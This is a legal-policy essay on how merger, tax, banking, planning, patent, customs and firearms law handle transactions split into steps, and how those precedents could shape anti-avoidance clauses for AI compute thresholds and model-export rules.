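The same move can affect a company's position under American law, which restricts the supply of chips to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. If a start-up with no Chinese parent moves its headquarters to Singapore, the restriction may no longer apply, even though its founders, engineers and code are the same. China could then treat the relocation as an export of Chinese technology while the United States no longer treats the company as Chinese.

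## Deals and payments split into steps: mergers, tax, banking and planning law

Merger, tax, banking and planning rules often apply only above a threshold, and people have long split deals, payments and building projects to stay below it. In response, courts and legislatures sometimes treat a series of steps as one. Depending on the field, an authority has to prove the purpose behind the steps, a link between them, or only their combined effect.

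### Canon's purchase through an interim buyer

Under EU law, companies planning a large merger must notify the European Commission and wait for clearance before carrying it out. In early 2016, Toshiba wanted to sell its medical equipment subsidiary, Toshiba Medical Systems (TMSC), and show the money in its accounts by 31 March. Canon wanted to buy TMSC, but the merger authorities could not finish their reviews in time. The General Court of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses the action brought by Canon* (2022), a press release on case T-609/19, describes how the companies divided the purchase:

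1. On 17 March 2016, MS Holding, a company created for the deal, bought voting shares in TMSC for about €800. Canon paid the full price of about €5.28 billion for one non-voting share and options on the remaining voting shares.
2. On 19 December, after the Commission had cleared the merger, Canon exercised its options. TMSC bought back the shares that MS Holding held.

Canon argued that it had waited as the law required, because it gained control only in December. The Commission disagreed and in June 2019 imposed two fines totalling €28 million, one for failing to notify in time and one for carrying out part of the merger before clearance. The General Court upheld both fines in May 2022.

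To decide whether the steps formed a single merger, the court asked whether the companies would have agreed to each one in isolation. It then asked whether the March step contributed to a lasting change of control, even if it didn't transfer control by itself. The court found that the step did contribute, because it let Toshiba give up TMSC and keep the money for good, and gave Canon the sole power to choose TMSC's final owner even if the authorities refused clearance.

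Not every preparatory step breaches the waiting period. White & Case's *EU General Court confirms EC decision fining Canon €28 million* contrasts the case with *Ernst & Young* (2018), in which a company ended a cooperation agreement before clearance. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, found no breach because ending the agreement had no direct functional link with the change of control. The law firm considers the Canon ruling far-reaching, since Canon never ran TMSC before clearance. But the waiting period also lets the authority refuse a deal while the seller can still keep the business, and by the end of March Toshiba had been paid and had given up TMSC. The firm's objection would be stronger if the period existed only to stop buyers from taking over early.

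Canon had just over two months to appeal on points of law. *Mapping Reversals* (Schrepel and Parrish, 2025) lists the Court of Justice's competition judgments up to the end of November 2024, and none of those on appeals from 2022 onwards involves Canon. The list would not include an appeal that was withdrawn or still pending, so anyone relying on the ruling should check the court's register.

The fines came to about 0.5% of the price, and The Recycler's *Canon to appeal EU Commission fine* (2019) notes that the Commission's decision left the acquisition in effect.

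### The American rule on avoidance devices

The same purchase broke American law, according to the Department of Justice's complaint in *United States v. Canon Inc. and Toshiba Corporation* (2019). The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (HSR Act) also requires companies to notify authorities of large deals and wait before completing them. Under its general anti-avoidance rule, 16 CFR 801.90 (Code of Federal Regulations, *Transactions or devices for avoidance*, 2010), authorities must disregard any transaction or device used "for the purpose of avoiding" the Act and look at the "substance of the transaction".

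The companies supplied much of the evidence of purpose by admitting that merger review periods kept them from completing an ordinary purchase by the end of Toshiba's financial year. To judge the deal's substance, the department asked who would gain or lose if TMSC's value changed, who controlled the votes and who could dispose of the shares. MS Holding was due a fixed sum however TMSC performed. Canon could not get its $6.1 billion back even if the authorities blocked the deal, and it would pay only about a dollar in total to exercise its options. The department concluded that Canon had owned TMSC since March.

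The maximum penalty was $40,000 a day. The department counted 159 days, from 17 March until the waiting period on a corrected filing ended on 22 August, and so asked for at least $6.36 million from each company. The companies settled for $2.5 million each, together less than 0.1% of the deal's price, without admitting a violation.

Canon always intended to notify the deal, and it did so before exercising its options. In a comment on the case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares merger enforcement with the department, said that the rule applies whether a device eliminates a filing or delays it. AI laws need to cover delay just as clearly, because releasing a model early often postpones a duty without removing it.

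In a more recent case, the FTC alleged that in July 2024 Edwards Lifesciences bought JC Medical, which was testing a heart valve device, for $115 million plus later milestone payments. Only deals above $119.5 million needed a filing. As part of the same arrangement, Edwards agreed to invest $25 million in the seller, Genesis MedTech, which brought the total to at least $140 million. A day later, Edwards tried to acquire JenaValve, JC Medical's only competitor, but a court blocked the deal in January 2026.

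The department filed the complaint and a proposed settlement on 13 July 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC and DOJ Secure $12 Million Settlement for HSR Act Violations* (2026). Weil's *Mind the Threshold* reports that Edwards had told JenaValve it would not file because the deal was "below the threshold! Intentional". Edwards and Genesis deny wrongdoing but agreed to pay $12 million between them, a record for failing to file. For five years, Edwards must also notify the FTC before acquiring an interest in any company with a similar device.

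Few companies leave evidence like that, and what counts as avoidance is still changing. A company that pays a special dividend shortly before a sale reduces its own value, which may bring its price below the threshold. FTC staff used to say that a special dividend could never be an avoidance device, but the FTC has withdrawn that guidance and now looks at the transaction as a whole.

Nvidia's deal with Groq, a maker of AI chips, is harder to classify. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and agreed to hire its key employees, without buying the company's shares or assets. It apparently made no HSR filing (HSF Kramer, *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance*, 2026). If Nvidia wanted only the licence and the engineers, the form of the deal matches its substance. The argument that Nvidia structured the deal to avoid filing would be stronger if Groq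 had little business left afterwards.

### Tax and the step transaction doctrine

Evelyn Gregory owned all the shares in United Mortgage, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. If United Mortgage had transferred the Monitor shares directly to her, she would have owed tax on a dividend. In September 1928 she set up a new company, Averill, and had United Mortgage transfer the shares to it. She dissolved Averill six days after creating it, received the Monitor shares and sold them for $133,333.33. After deducting part of the cost of her original investment, she reported a capital gain of $76,007.88, which the law taxed more lightly than a dividend.

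Each step followed the wording of the statute on company reorganisations. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court accepted that taxpayers may lower their taxes by any legal means. It set Gregory's tax motive aside but held that she had not done what the statute intended, because Averill never did any business and existed only to pass on the shares. She therefore owed tax as if United Mortgage had paid her a dividend.

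Courts later developed the step transaction doctrine, which has three tests for treating formally separate steps as one:

- **Binding commitment:** when someone took the first step, was that person legally bound to take the later ones?
- **Mutual interdependence:** would the earlier steps have been fruitless without the later ones?
- **End result:** did the person intend from the outset to reach a particular result by taking all the steps?

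For example, a woman owns a building that cost her $200,000 and is now worth $1 million. She transfers it to a new company in return for all 100 of its shares. Under section 351 of the US tax code, she owes no tax yet on her $800,000 gain if the people who transferred property to the company own at least 80% of it immediately afterwards. A month later, she sells 40 shares to an investor for $400,000.

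If the steps are treated as separate, she owned 100% immediately after the transfer, and only her gain on the 40 shares is taxable now. Those shares carry $80,000 of the building's original cost, so the gain is $320,000. If the steps are treated as one, she ended up with 60%, and the whole $800,000 gain on the building is taxable. In the table, she had always planned to sell 40 shares but had not signed a contract before the transfer. Forming the company also limited her liability for the building, so she had a reason to do it whether or not anyone invested.

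| Test | Answer on these facts | Treatment | Taxable gain now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | She was free not to sell | Separate steps | $320,000 |
| Mutual interdependence | The company was useful without the sale | Separate steps | $320,000 |
| End result | She planned the 60/40 split from the start | One transaction | $800,000 |

Courts haven't settled which test applies to which kind of case, so her lawyer couldn't be sure of the outcome. The binding commitment test is the easiest to predict but the easiest to avoid, since she only has to delay signing. In *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968), the Supreme Court applied it against shareholders who wanted two distributions treated as one. Their company had distributed about 57% of a subsidiary's shares in 1961 and the rest in 1963. The first distribution didn't qualify for tax-free treatment by itself, and the company had made no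 binding commitment to the second.

She could also change the order. If the investor first bought 40% of the building and they then both transferred their portions to the company, together they would own 100% of the company. She would normally be taxed on only $320,000, although the final ownership is the same. Section 351 openly allows this because it counts everyone who contributes property.

The basic remedy in tax is to collect the tax owed on the real transaction, with interest. A 2010 statute adds a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax if the transaction had no economic substance, or 40% if the taxpayer also didn't disclose the relevant facts.

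Courts can merge steps or disregard them, but they are reluctant to invent steps. In *Esmark v. Commissioner* (1988), Mobil bought more than half of Esmark's shares from the public and swapped them for an Esmark subsidiary. The tax authority wanted to treat the deal as a sale of the subsidiary for cash, followed by Esmark buying back its own shares. The Tax Court refused, even though the companies had chosen the structure for tax reasons. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator could treat an early release and later training as one project, but it could not treat a model that never left the company as released.

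### Cash deposits below $10,000

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. They must also add together transactions that they know are by or for the same person on the same business day. A customer who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $6,000 in the afternoon therefore triggers a report, but one who makes the second deposit the next day does not. Splitting transactions to evade the report has been a federal crime, called structuring, since 1986 (31 USC 5324). The offence applies no matter how much time passes between the transactions.

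Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 from blackjack. He returned with $100,000 in cash, but the casino told him it would have to report any cash payment above $10,000. It lent him a limousine and sent an employee with him to nearby banks. Once he learned that banks had to file reports too, he bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each, each from a different bank. A jury convicted him of structuring.

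In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reversed Ratzlaf's conviction by five votes to four. The statute then punished only people who broke it "willfully", so prosecutors had to prove that Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal, not just that he knew about the reports and meant to avoid them. The majority thought people might split payments without realising it was wrong, and gave the example of a shopkeeper who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week because she worries that a report will lead to a tax audit.

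Congress removed the wilfulness requirement for structuring in September of that year. Prosecutors must still show that the person knew of the reporting duty and split the transaction to evade it, but no longer that the person knew splitting was a crime. The shopkeeper would now probably be guilty. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in serious cases.

Structuring is an offence even if the money comes from a legal source, and for years the Internal Revenue Service seized bank accounts on suspicion of structuring alone. A 2017 review by the Treasury's tax inspector found that most of the cases it sampled involved legally earned money. In 2019, Congress limited the service's structuring seizures to money from an illegal source or money structured to hide another crime, but it did not change the offence.

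### Size thresholds in planning law

A 1985 EU directive requires an environmental assessment before a government permits a project likely to significantly affect the environment. For many types of project, member states could set thresholds for which ones needed assessing. Ireland based its thresholds on area, such as 50 hectares for peat extraction and, originally, 200 hectares for new forest.

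A series of small projects could therefore destroy a bog without anyone assessing the damage. In *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96), decided in 1999, the Court of Justice noted that Ireland had not assessed any peat extraction projects, although small-scale extraction had become mechanised and much more intensive. Landowners in some areas had also used public grants to plant forests close together, without any assessment.

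The court held that a state exceeds its discretion if it sets a threshold based only on size, because a small project in a fragile place can do serious harm. Ireland had also failed to ensure that developers could not defeat the directive by splitting projects. The ruling covered more than deliberate splitting, and the Commission didn't have to show that the landowners had coordinated their plans or knew about the thresholds. The court reasoned that if a state ignores cumulative effects, every project of a certain type may escape assessment even though together they are likely to do significant damage.

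The remedy was a declaration that Ireland had broken EU law, which obliged it to change its rules but did not restore any bog. A fine requires a second case, which Ireland faced over a wind farm at Derrybrien in County Galway, where construction on peat led to a large landslide in 2003. The Court of Justice ruled in 2008 that the project should have been assessed before construction, and it condemned Ireland's practice of letting developers build first and apply for permission later. In 2019 the court ordered Ireland to pay €5 million, plus €15,000 for every further day of delay, because it still had not carried out a proper assessment.

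### Intent, linkage and cumulative effect

| Basis of the test | Examples | What the authority must show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | HSR rule 801.90; structuring | Someone chose the steps to avoid the duty | Misses accidental gaps and well-hidden motives |
| Linkage | Canon in the EU; mutual interdependence in tax | The steps depend on one another or serve one transaction | Misses steps that make sense separately |
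| Cumulative effect | *Commission v Ireland*; same-day cash totals | The combined effect or amount is large enough | Can burden people who each did little |

The end-result test in tax law combines intent with linkage, because it depends on whether someone planned all the steps, whatever their reason. The owner of the building could meet it without having thought about tax.

Banking law uses two of these approaches together. The same-day total is mechanical and easy to apply, and the offence of structuring covers people who spread their payments over several days to avoid it. A similar offence could discourage an AI developer from waiting thirteen months to escape a one-year counting period, but only if a prosecutor could prove why the developer had waited.

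### Training steps with reasons of their own

Proving that would usually be harder in AI. MS Holding had no real business reason to own TMSC, and Averill did nothing in the six days it existed except receive and pass on shares. But each stage of training changes the model, and an ordinary product plan could explain why a developer released an early version and then trained it further.

The American complaint against Canon distinguished the reason for selling TMSC, which was to improve Toshiba's accounts, from the reason for the unusual structure, which was to avoid the waiting period. An AI regulator could likewise accept that a developer had good reasons to train and release its model, and ask only why it released the model before the last stage. If the developer had planned to release in June, after post-training, and moved the date to March on legal advice, the change of date would need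 its own explanation. If the developer had been releasing early versions since before the law existed, the regulator would have a weak case.

Linkage tests also need adapting. Post-training always depends on pre-training, so asking whether the later stage depends on the earlier one would join the two in every case. A better question is whether the developer would have pre-trained and released the model without the later stage. If the early version sells well by itself, the developer probably would have, and the steps remain separate. Under the end-result test, by contrast, a court could join each version to all the later ones, because nearly every developer intends to keep improving its model.

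Counting cumulative compute avoids the question of purpose, which is why the EU's running total and California's reference to "subsequent" training work well for a single developer. Cumulative counting works less well when unrelated developers modify a model in turn, as when Cedar took the total past 10^25 FLOP. Planning law handles a similar chain by considering existing projects when someone applies for permission for the next one, so the last applicant may have to pay for an assessment that earlier ones avoided. That applicant can inspect the bog for signs of earlier work, but Cedar may have no way to find out how much compute Alder and Birch used.

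## Goods finished after the regulated moment: patents, customs and firearms

Patent, customs and firearms laws often apply to a product as it is on a particular day, such as the day someone makes, imports or sells it. A business that puts off the last step of production until after that day may escape the law without splitting any deal or payment.

### Shrimp machines in three boxes

Laitram held American patents on machines for deveining shrimp, and a court had barred its competitor Deepsouth from making, using or selling the machines in the United States. Deepsouth still made all the parts there and shipped them in three boxes to foreign customers, who could assemble the 1¾-ton machine in less than an hour. It charged the same price as for an assembled machine. Its president told a Brazilian customer that the company could make everything in the United States, except that two parts "must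 not be assembled" there.

In *Deepsouth Packing Co. v. Laitram Corp.* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled for Deepsouth by five votes to four. The parts were ordinary, and Laitram's patents covered only the combination. Nobody had assembled that combination in the United States, and using it abroad did not infringe an American patent. Deepsouth wasn't liable for helping its customers infringe either, because they hadn't infringed. The majority wanted "a clear and certain signal from Congress" before extending a patent further, and noted that Laitram had foreign patents to rely on.

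The appeals court had ruled the other way, holding that a company "makes" a machine when it makes substantially all the parts. Patently-O's *Exporting Patents* (2022) quotes the court's warning that a company could otherwise escape liability by leaving out one important screw. Justice Blackmun agreed in his dissent and compared the customer's work to that of a father assembling his daughter's doll house on Christmas Eve. He added that the case might be different if even one vital part came from abroad.

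Deepsouth's motive made no difference because patent law had no rule against avoidance devices. Under the American merger rule on such devices, the letter to Brazil would have been strong evidence against the company. In the patent case, it only confirmed where the last step would take place.

### Congress's answer and the master disk

Congress responded directly to the ruling in 1984, according to Mondaq's *The Legend of the Golden Master Lives On*. Section 271(f) of the patent statute makes a company liable if it supplies all or a substantial portion of an invention's components from the United States and actively induces someone to combine them abroad in a way that would infringe if done in the United States. The section also covers a single component made specially for the invention, if the supplier knows this and intends such a combination. The comparison with domestic infringement is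 useful to drafters because it considers the same steps in two places, much as a test for sequencing gaps does.

The section did not cover a later case about software. AT&T held a patent on a device for encoding and compressing recorded speech, and a computer could infringe it once someone installed Windows. Microsoft sent foreign computer makers what WilmerHale's *Microsoft v. AT&T* calls a "golden master", a disk from which the makers copied Windows. They installed the copies, not the master, on computers they sold abroad.

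The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in patent and customs cases, held Microsoft liable. It treated copying as part of supplying software, because anyone with a master can make exact copies quickly and cheaply. The Supreme Court reversed in *Microsoft v. AT&T* (2007), with one justice dissenting. The components were the copies installed in the computers, and the manufacturers had made those abroad, so Microsoft had not supplied them from the United States. Congress could have extended section 271(f) to "information, instructions, or tools" from which someone can readily generate components, but it hadn't. The Congressional Research Service points out that Microsoft escaped liability even though it intended the copying.

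Model weights resemble the master disk more than the shrimp machine. Deepsouth had to ship three boxes for every machine, and each shipment gave the authorities another chance to stop it. A developer needs to send weights only once, because the recipient can copy them to ten data centres, train each copy differently and pass on the results without anything else leaving the country.

Suppose an export law requires a licence to supply weights for further training above a threshold. If a court followed *Microsoft*, the law might cover the file that the developer sent but not the copy that the recipient trained. A drafter can prevent this by giving every copy the same legal status as the original file. That rule would not cover the trained version, because training produces new weights, whereas the computer makers in *Microsoft* did not change Windows, so the law also has to cover further training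 expressly.

### Vans with temporary rear seats

Ford imported its Transit Connect vans from Turkey. The American duty was 2.5% on passenger vehicles and 25% on cargo vehicles. For example, the duty on a $20,000 van would be $500 as a passenger vehicle and $5,000 as a cargo vehicle.

Ford shipped these vans with rear seats and seat belts, but customers received many of them as two-seat cargo vehicles. After the vans cleared customs, and before they left the port, a contractor took out the seats and covered the floor. Removing a seat took less than a minute. Ford had already cut the cost of the seats by leaving out the headrests, using cheaper fabric and removing some of the back-support wires.

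Customs officials normally classify goods by their condition on arrival. The Court of International Trade applied that rule in 2017 and found for Ford, because the vans had arrived with rear seats and it was immaterial that the seats were later removed. The court regarded the seats as lawful tariff engineering, which means designing a product to qualify for a lower duty.

In *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019), the Federal Circuit reversed that ruling. The lower duty applied to vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons", and the court held that this wording required it to consider what Ford intended. It therefore considered Ford's plans from before the vans were shipped as well as their condition on arrival.

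Many structural features, including the chassis and engine, suggested a passenger vehicle, but the flimsy seats, the advertising and the sales records suggested a cargo vehicle. Before anyone ordered or built the vans, Ford had also hired the contractor to discard every rear seat. The court therefore applied the 25% duty.

Ford lost because of the tariff's wording, not a general rule against temporary features. In an earlier case, an importer shipped bicycles with narrow tyres to qualify for a category of bicycles "not designed for use with" wide ones. The Federal Circuit refused to consider the maker's intention because that wording depended on whether the bicycles could take wider tyres. In Ford's case, the court declined to decide whether the seats were a disguise, an argument that could have applied under any tariff wording. Customs Law's *CAFC Orders U-Turn in Ford Transit Case* (2019)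 stresses that tariff engineering remains lawful.

The judgment does not fit this distinction neatly, because the court said it was looking at Ford's plans before importation but also relied on what happened to the vans afterwards. Ford objected to this in its petition to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case in June 2020 (SCOTUSblog's *Ford Motor Company v. United States*).

In March 2024, Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle claims that it had misclassified and undervalued the vans, according to the Justice Department's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty*. UPI (2024) reports that more than 160,000 vans were imported between 2009 and 2013. Ford admitted no liability (The Financial Express, *Ford to pay $365m in US import tariff evasion case*, 2024).

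### Gun kits and the "readily" test

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires firearms manufacturers and dealers to hold licences and keep records. Manufacturers must mark guns with serial numbers, and dealers must usually run background checks on buyers. The Act covers any weapon that can fire, is designed to fire or "may readily be converted" to do so. It separately covers a gun's frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism.

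Some companies sold kits for building a gun at home and claimed that the Act didn't apply because a kit was not yet a firearm. The resulting weapons had no serial numbers. Police and other agencies asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

A 2022 rule from the federal firearms agency, ATF, covers kits and partly finished frames if someone can readily complete them. To decide whether someone can do so "readily", ATF considers the time, ease, expertise and equipment required, and whether the other parts are available. The rule doesn't cover raw material, such as an unformed block of metal.

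The Supreme Court upheld these provisions by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). The majority used a kit called "Buy Build Shoot" as an example. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit built a pistol from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and instructions from YouTube.

The Act expressly counts starter guns as weapons, so the Court used them as a benchmark. A person with no special knowledge can convert a starter gun to fire bullets in less than an hour. The majority reasoned that if a starter gun can be readily converted, so can a kit that takes no more time or skill.

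The clause on frames contains no such phrase, so the majority relied partly on ordinary speech, in which people call a flat-packed table a table before they assemble it. The frame in the record needed only a few minutes' work to remove plastic tabs and drill holes. ATF had also treated some unfinished frames as firearms for decades.

### What the justices disputed and left open

The lawsuit was a facial challenge, meaning that it attacked the rule itself rather than its application to a particular product. The challengers argued that the Act never covers kits or unfinished frames, so the majority had to find only that it sometimes does. The Court did not decide how much work a kit can require before it falls outside the Act, or how far ATF may consider tools, instructions and jigs (guides that show a buyer where to cut or drill).

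Justice Thomas argued in dissent that an object which becomes a frame only after conversion isn't a frame yet. Congress had applied "readily be converted" to weapons but not to frames, and he thought the omission was deliberate. He also objected that, under ATF's rule, whether a piece of metal was a firearm could depend on whether the seller included a jig.

Thomas also objected to the standard for facial challenges. Suppose a statute covers motorcycles and an agency defines them to include every motor vehicle. That definition is plainly wrong, but it would survive if the only test were whether some of the vehicles are motorcycles. Justice Alito also criticised this standard in a separate dissent. The New Republic's *The Supreme Court's Illusory Consensus on Ghost Guns* counts Thomas as the only justice who disagreed with the majority on the substance.

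Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, worried that an honest seller might not know which kits the rule covers. For most of the duties, prosecutors must prove that the seller knew the conduct was unlawful, but they don't have to prove this for background checks. Justice Sotomayor answered that a manufacturer in doubt can ask ATF to classify its product. ATF can change its rule without new legislation, so a drafter borrowing the wording should check the current regulation.

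### The same three responses for an unfinished model

Suppose a law requires a licence to export the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and sends the weights to a foreign partner, which trains it with another 10^25. The finished model has taken 1.05 × 10^26 operations, but the developer needed no licence on the day of the transfer.

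| Response | Would it cover the transfer? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate components, as in section 271(f) | Yes, if the developer induced the partner to finish the training | A partner that decides on the extra training by itself |
| Look at intended use, as in *Ford* | Yes, if the developer designed the model to pass the threshold | A developer with no settled plan |
| Cover what someone can readily complete, as with gun kits | Depends on the partner's chips and skill | A developer that stops training slightly earlier |

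A rule modelled on section 271(f) would require a licence if the developer induced training abroad that would have taken the model past the threshold at home. The developer could avoid the rule by sending its training data and methods instead of the weights, but this is much less attractive because the partner would then have to pay for the whole training run. Extending the rule to "information, instructions, or tools" would cover such transfers, but also a great deal of ordinary research.

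Under an intended-use rule, a contract for the partner to carry out the last 10^25 operations would be evidence of intended use, like Ford's contract to remove the seats. But Ford built each van to order and knew exactly what would happen to it. A developer may not know what a customer will do with a model, and almost every developer expects somebody to train its model further.

Intended use is a better test for temporary changes. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse hacking requests, submit it for official assessment, and then remove the refusals for a customer under a contract signed before the assessment. The refusals work during the assessment, just as the vans had seats when they arrived. A rule requiring assessment of the version the developer intends to supply would cover this case.

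Whether someone can "readily" finish the training depends heavily on who receives the weights. A partner with the equivalent of the 300 rented servers in Malaysia would need about four months for the last 10^25 operations, while one with 100,000 chips of the same speed would need about three days. ATF could test a kit with tools that almost anyone can buy, but an export authority would have to ask what equipment each recipient has, which it couldn't do for published weights.

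Other items the developer sends with the weights could also be relevant, as a jig might be for a gun frame. Training software usually keeps an optimiser state, a record derived from earlier updates that helps a developer resume a run smoothly. Customers who only want to use a model don't need it, so including it suggests that the recipient will continue the training. But a developer could send it a week later, so the rule would have to count anything the developer supplies separately.

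A "readily" test also has no obvious stopping point. If the law covered every model that needs no more than 15% extra training to pass 10^26 operations, the effective threshold would be about 8.7 × 10^25. A developer could stop at 8.6 × 10^25 and let its partner add 1.5 × 10^25. The law would have lowered the threshold without closing the gap. ATF has less trouble drawing a line, because a block of metal needs far more work than a nearly finished frame.

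### An unfinished model already works

Deepsouth's boxed parts couldn't clean shrimp until someone assembled them, and a gun kit can't fire until someone completes it, but a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations can already write code and answer questions. If the partner only continues the pre-training, the change may be slight. With the scaling exponent of −0.15 that Pistillo and Villalobos use, the last 10^25 operations lower the reducible part of the model's loss by about 1.5%, less than the 2% they treat as detectable. In that case, exporting the model before that stage is nearly as serious as exporting it afterwards, and a lower threshold would be a more direct remedy than a rule on unfinished models.

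If the partner uses those operations for reinforcement learning in hacking, that training may add most of the dangerous skill. The partner would then be doing more than Deepsouth's customers did, because it would be creating something that wasn't shipped to it. Blackmun's dissent would be a weak precedent for treating the model as finished before export, since he thought the result might differ if one vital part were made abroad.

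The "readily" test fits capability thresholds better, because a regulator can specify a task that the completed model must be able to perform. An agency could adapt ATF's 21-minute experiment. It would give an engineer new to the model the weights, public instructions and a fixed amount of time and computation, then see whether the engineer could get the model to perform the task. The engineer could remove refusals, add tools or fine-tune the model, in any order. The law would need to state the limits on time and computation, so that a developer could run the same trial in a secure setting before sending the weights.

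That trial has to come before the transfer. The United States could still collect money from Ford 15 years after the first vans arrived, but a penalty can't bring back weights that a recipient has already copied. ATF's practice of classifying products at a manufacturer's request is therefore a better model for AI than the customs settlement, provided the developer must wait for the classification.

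## Drafting rules that hold whatever the order

A drafter can close a sequencing gap in nine main ways. Each burdens somebody, and most leave a smaller gap. The sample clauses below use the invented rule's threshold of 10^26 operations. The other figures are illustrations, and a legislature would need to choose its own.

### Plans and counts

If a duty begins with a developer's plans, the developer can't avoid it by delaying release or by never releasing the model:

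> Before starting any training, a developer must notify the authority if it expects, or reasonably should expect, the model's count to pass 10^26 operations.

The words "reasonably should expect" cover a developer that approves one stage of training while reserving chips for the next. They don't cover a real change of plan, so a developer that decides on more training a year after release gives notice only then. Developers already estimate compute before a large run, so notice alone adds little work. Requiring a full safety plan first would add far more, some of it wasted, because developers cancel some of the runs they plan. The authority would also have to read notices about models that are never built.

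The count itself needs a definition:

> A model's count includes all computation used to train it, before or after release. It also includes the computation used to train any model whose weights it started from, whoever trained that model, and any of the developer's own models whose outputs it was trained on. Each computation counts once.

This covers training after release, a chain of unrelated modifiers, and distillation within one company. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting even more, including abandoned branches of a project. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million but did not report the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from which V3 had partly learned. R1 had itself started from the base version of V3, so without the clause's last sentence that base would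 count twice.

Later companies in a chain bear most of the burden, because they need a figure that only the earlier ones have. The law should therefore require anyone who supplies weights to state how much of the training behind them counts toward the threshold. Casper and colleagues would instead exclude from a developer's count any open models it gets free from others, since records of their training are often missing and anyone can use them. They suggest still counting a developer's own open releases from roughly the previous six months. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-trained model and continue training it with the count back at zero.

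But a developer could wait seven months. Developers have records of their own models, so it is simpler to count those models whatever their age. The clause still leaves out a student model that learns from another company's teacher model, and it covers a tiny model for phones if the developer's own teacher model was large enough.

### Renewal, alternative triggers and deemed events

A developer could test a weak version of a model and later sell a much stronger one under the same name. To prevent that, a test has to expire:

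> A test covers later versions until the count is 25% higher than it was at the test, or until the developer adds tools, allows fine-tuning, publishes the weights or allows more computation per request.

Growth in the operation count has to be measured from the last test, not from the last version. Ten updates of 10% each multiply the count by 1.1^10, or about 2.6, although none of them alone reaches the 25% that triggers a new test. Using a percentage also keeps down the number of tests. As a model grows from 10^26 to 10^27 operations, its developer would have to test it about ten times (ln 10 ÷ ln 1.25 ≈ 10.3), compared with 90 times if a new test were required after every 10^25 operations.

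A developer can still stop at 24%. Companies that update their models continuously bear most of the burden, and their customers may wait longer for improvements.

A rule with only one measure invites developers to shift their effort to something it doesn't measure. Several triggers make that harder:

> The duties apply from the earliest date on which the model's count passes 10^26 operations, its development has cost $100 million, or it reaches a capability level listed in the Schedule.

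Casper and colleagues explain why cost and compute should be separate triggers. Generating training data by machine takes a lot of computation but little money, whereas paying people to write it takes no computation. A developer that switches between these methods to stay below one threshold therefore moves closer to the other.

The triggers work this way only if the clause joins them with "or". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) compares two versions of California's SB 1047. Under the May 2024 version, a model could qualify by meeting either the compute threshold or a capability test, so the test brought in more models. The final version instead required a model to meet both the compute threshold and a $100 million minimum training cost, so the bill would have covered fewer models as computing became cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million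 at first and the price then halved, a model trained with 1.9 × 10^26 operations would cost $95 million and fall outside the bill. An agency could have changed the compute threshold, but changing the cost minimum would have required a new statute.

Developers have to track three measures, and some expensive but harmless models will come under the rule. The capability trigger also gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. A drafter can reduce this incentive by applying the duty from the date the required tests would have found the ability, whether or not the developer ran them.

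Some gaps come from words such as "release" and "export", which a developer can read narrowly. A deeming clause fixes the date by treating listed events as a release or an export:

> A developer releases a model when it first lets anyone outside the team building the model use it, or lets the model change production code, start training runs or reach outside systems. Supplying a new version is a new release. Publishing weights is an export, and so is sending weights abroad for training that the developer has arranged and that will take the count past 10^26 operations.

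This covers internal use, previews, updates and models finished abroad. It misses any kind of access the drafter didn't think of, so somebody has to keep the list up to date. It also makes staff wait for a test before using a new model in their own work. The sentence on publication imposes the largest burden, because it lets the authority decide whether anyone may publish a model above the threshold. That burden falls on open developers and everyone who builds on their work, and the sentence would probably face a free-speech challenge in the United States. A legislature that doesn't want such a power should leave the sentence out and accept that published weights will go abroad.

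### Affiliates, successors and old models

Developers can divide work among companies as easily as among stages:

> A developer's training, spending, releases and exports include those of its affiliates, contractors working for it, and partners in a joint project. An affiliate is any company under common control with the developer now or in the past twelve months. Whoever acquires a model, or an exclusive right to use it, takes on the duties attached to the model.

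Courts already have comparable tools. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention veil piercing, which holds owners responsible for what their company does, and a labour law test that treats closely connected firms as one employer. They expect such tools to work well in AI because so few companies are at the frontier that an artificial split would be obvious.

The clause doesn't cover companies that merely follow one another's public plans. Casper and colleagues' definition of a developer has a similar limit, since it stops companies from splitting a project through open releases only if they have an agreement to do so. Buyers bear much of the burden because they have to investigate a model's training before they sign, and sellers may get a lower price as a result.

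A transitional rule should not protect what is really a new model:

> A model released before 1 January 2028 is exempt until 1 January 2030. The exemption ends earlier if the developer raises the model's count by 25% or makes a change that would require a new test. Work done only to reduce risk does not end the exemption.

Developers can still rush out releases in December 2027 to gain up to two years. Customers may also be left with an outdated model, because improving it would end the exemption. Without the last sentence, a developer might put off a security repair. But training often makes a model both safer and more capable, so a developer could present an ordinary upgrade as safety work. Casper and colleagues propose a similar exemption when counting compute, and would require an auditable explanation of why the work reduces risk without adding capabilities.

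### Designation and anti-avoidance

The remaining two clauses rely on an authority's judgement. One lets it add models that the thresholds miss:

> The authority may designate a model below the thresholds if evidence shows that it is about as capable as models above them. The authority must give reasons and hear the developer, and the duties begin 30 days after its decision.

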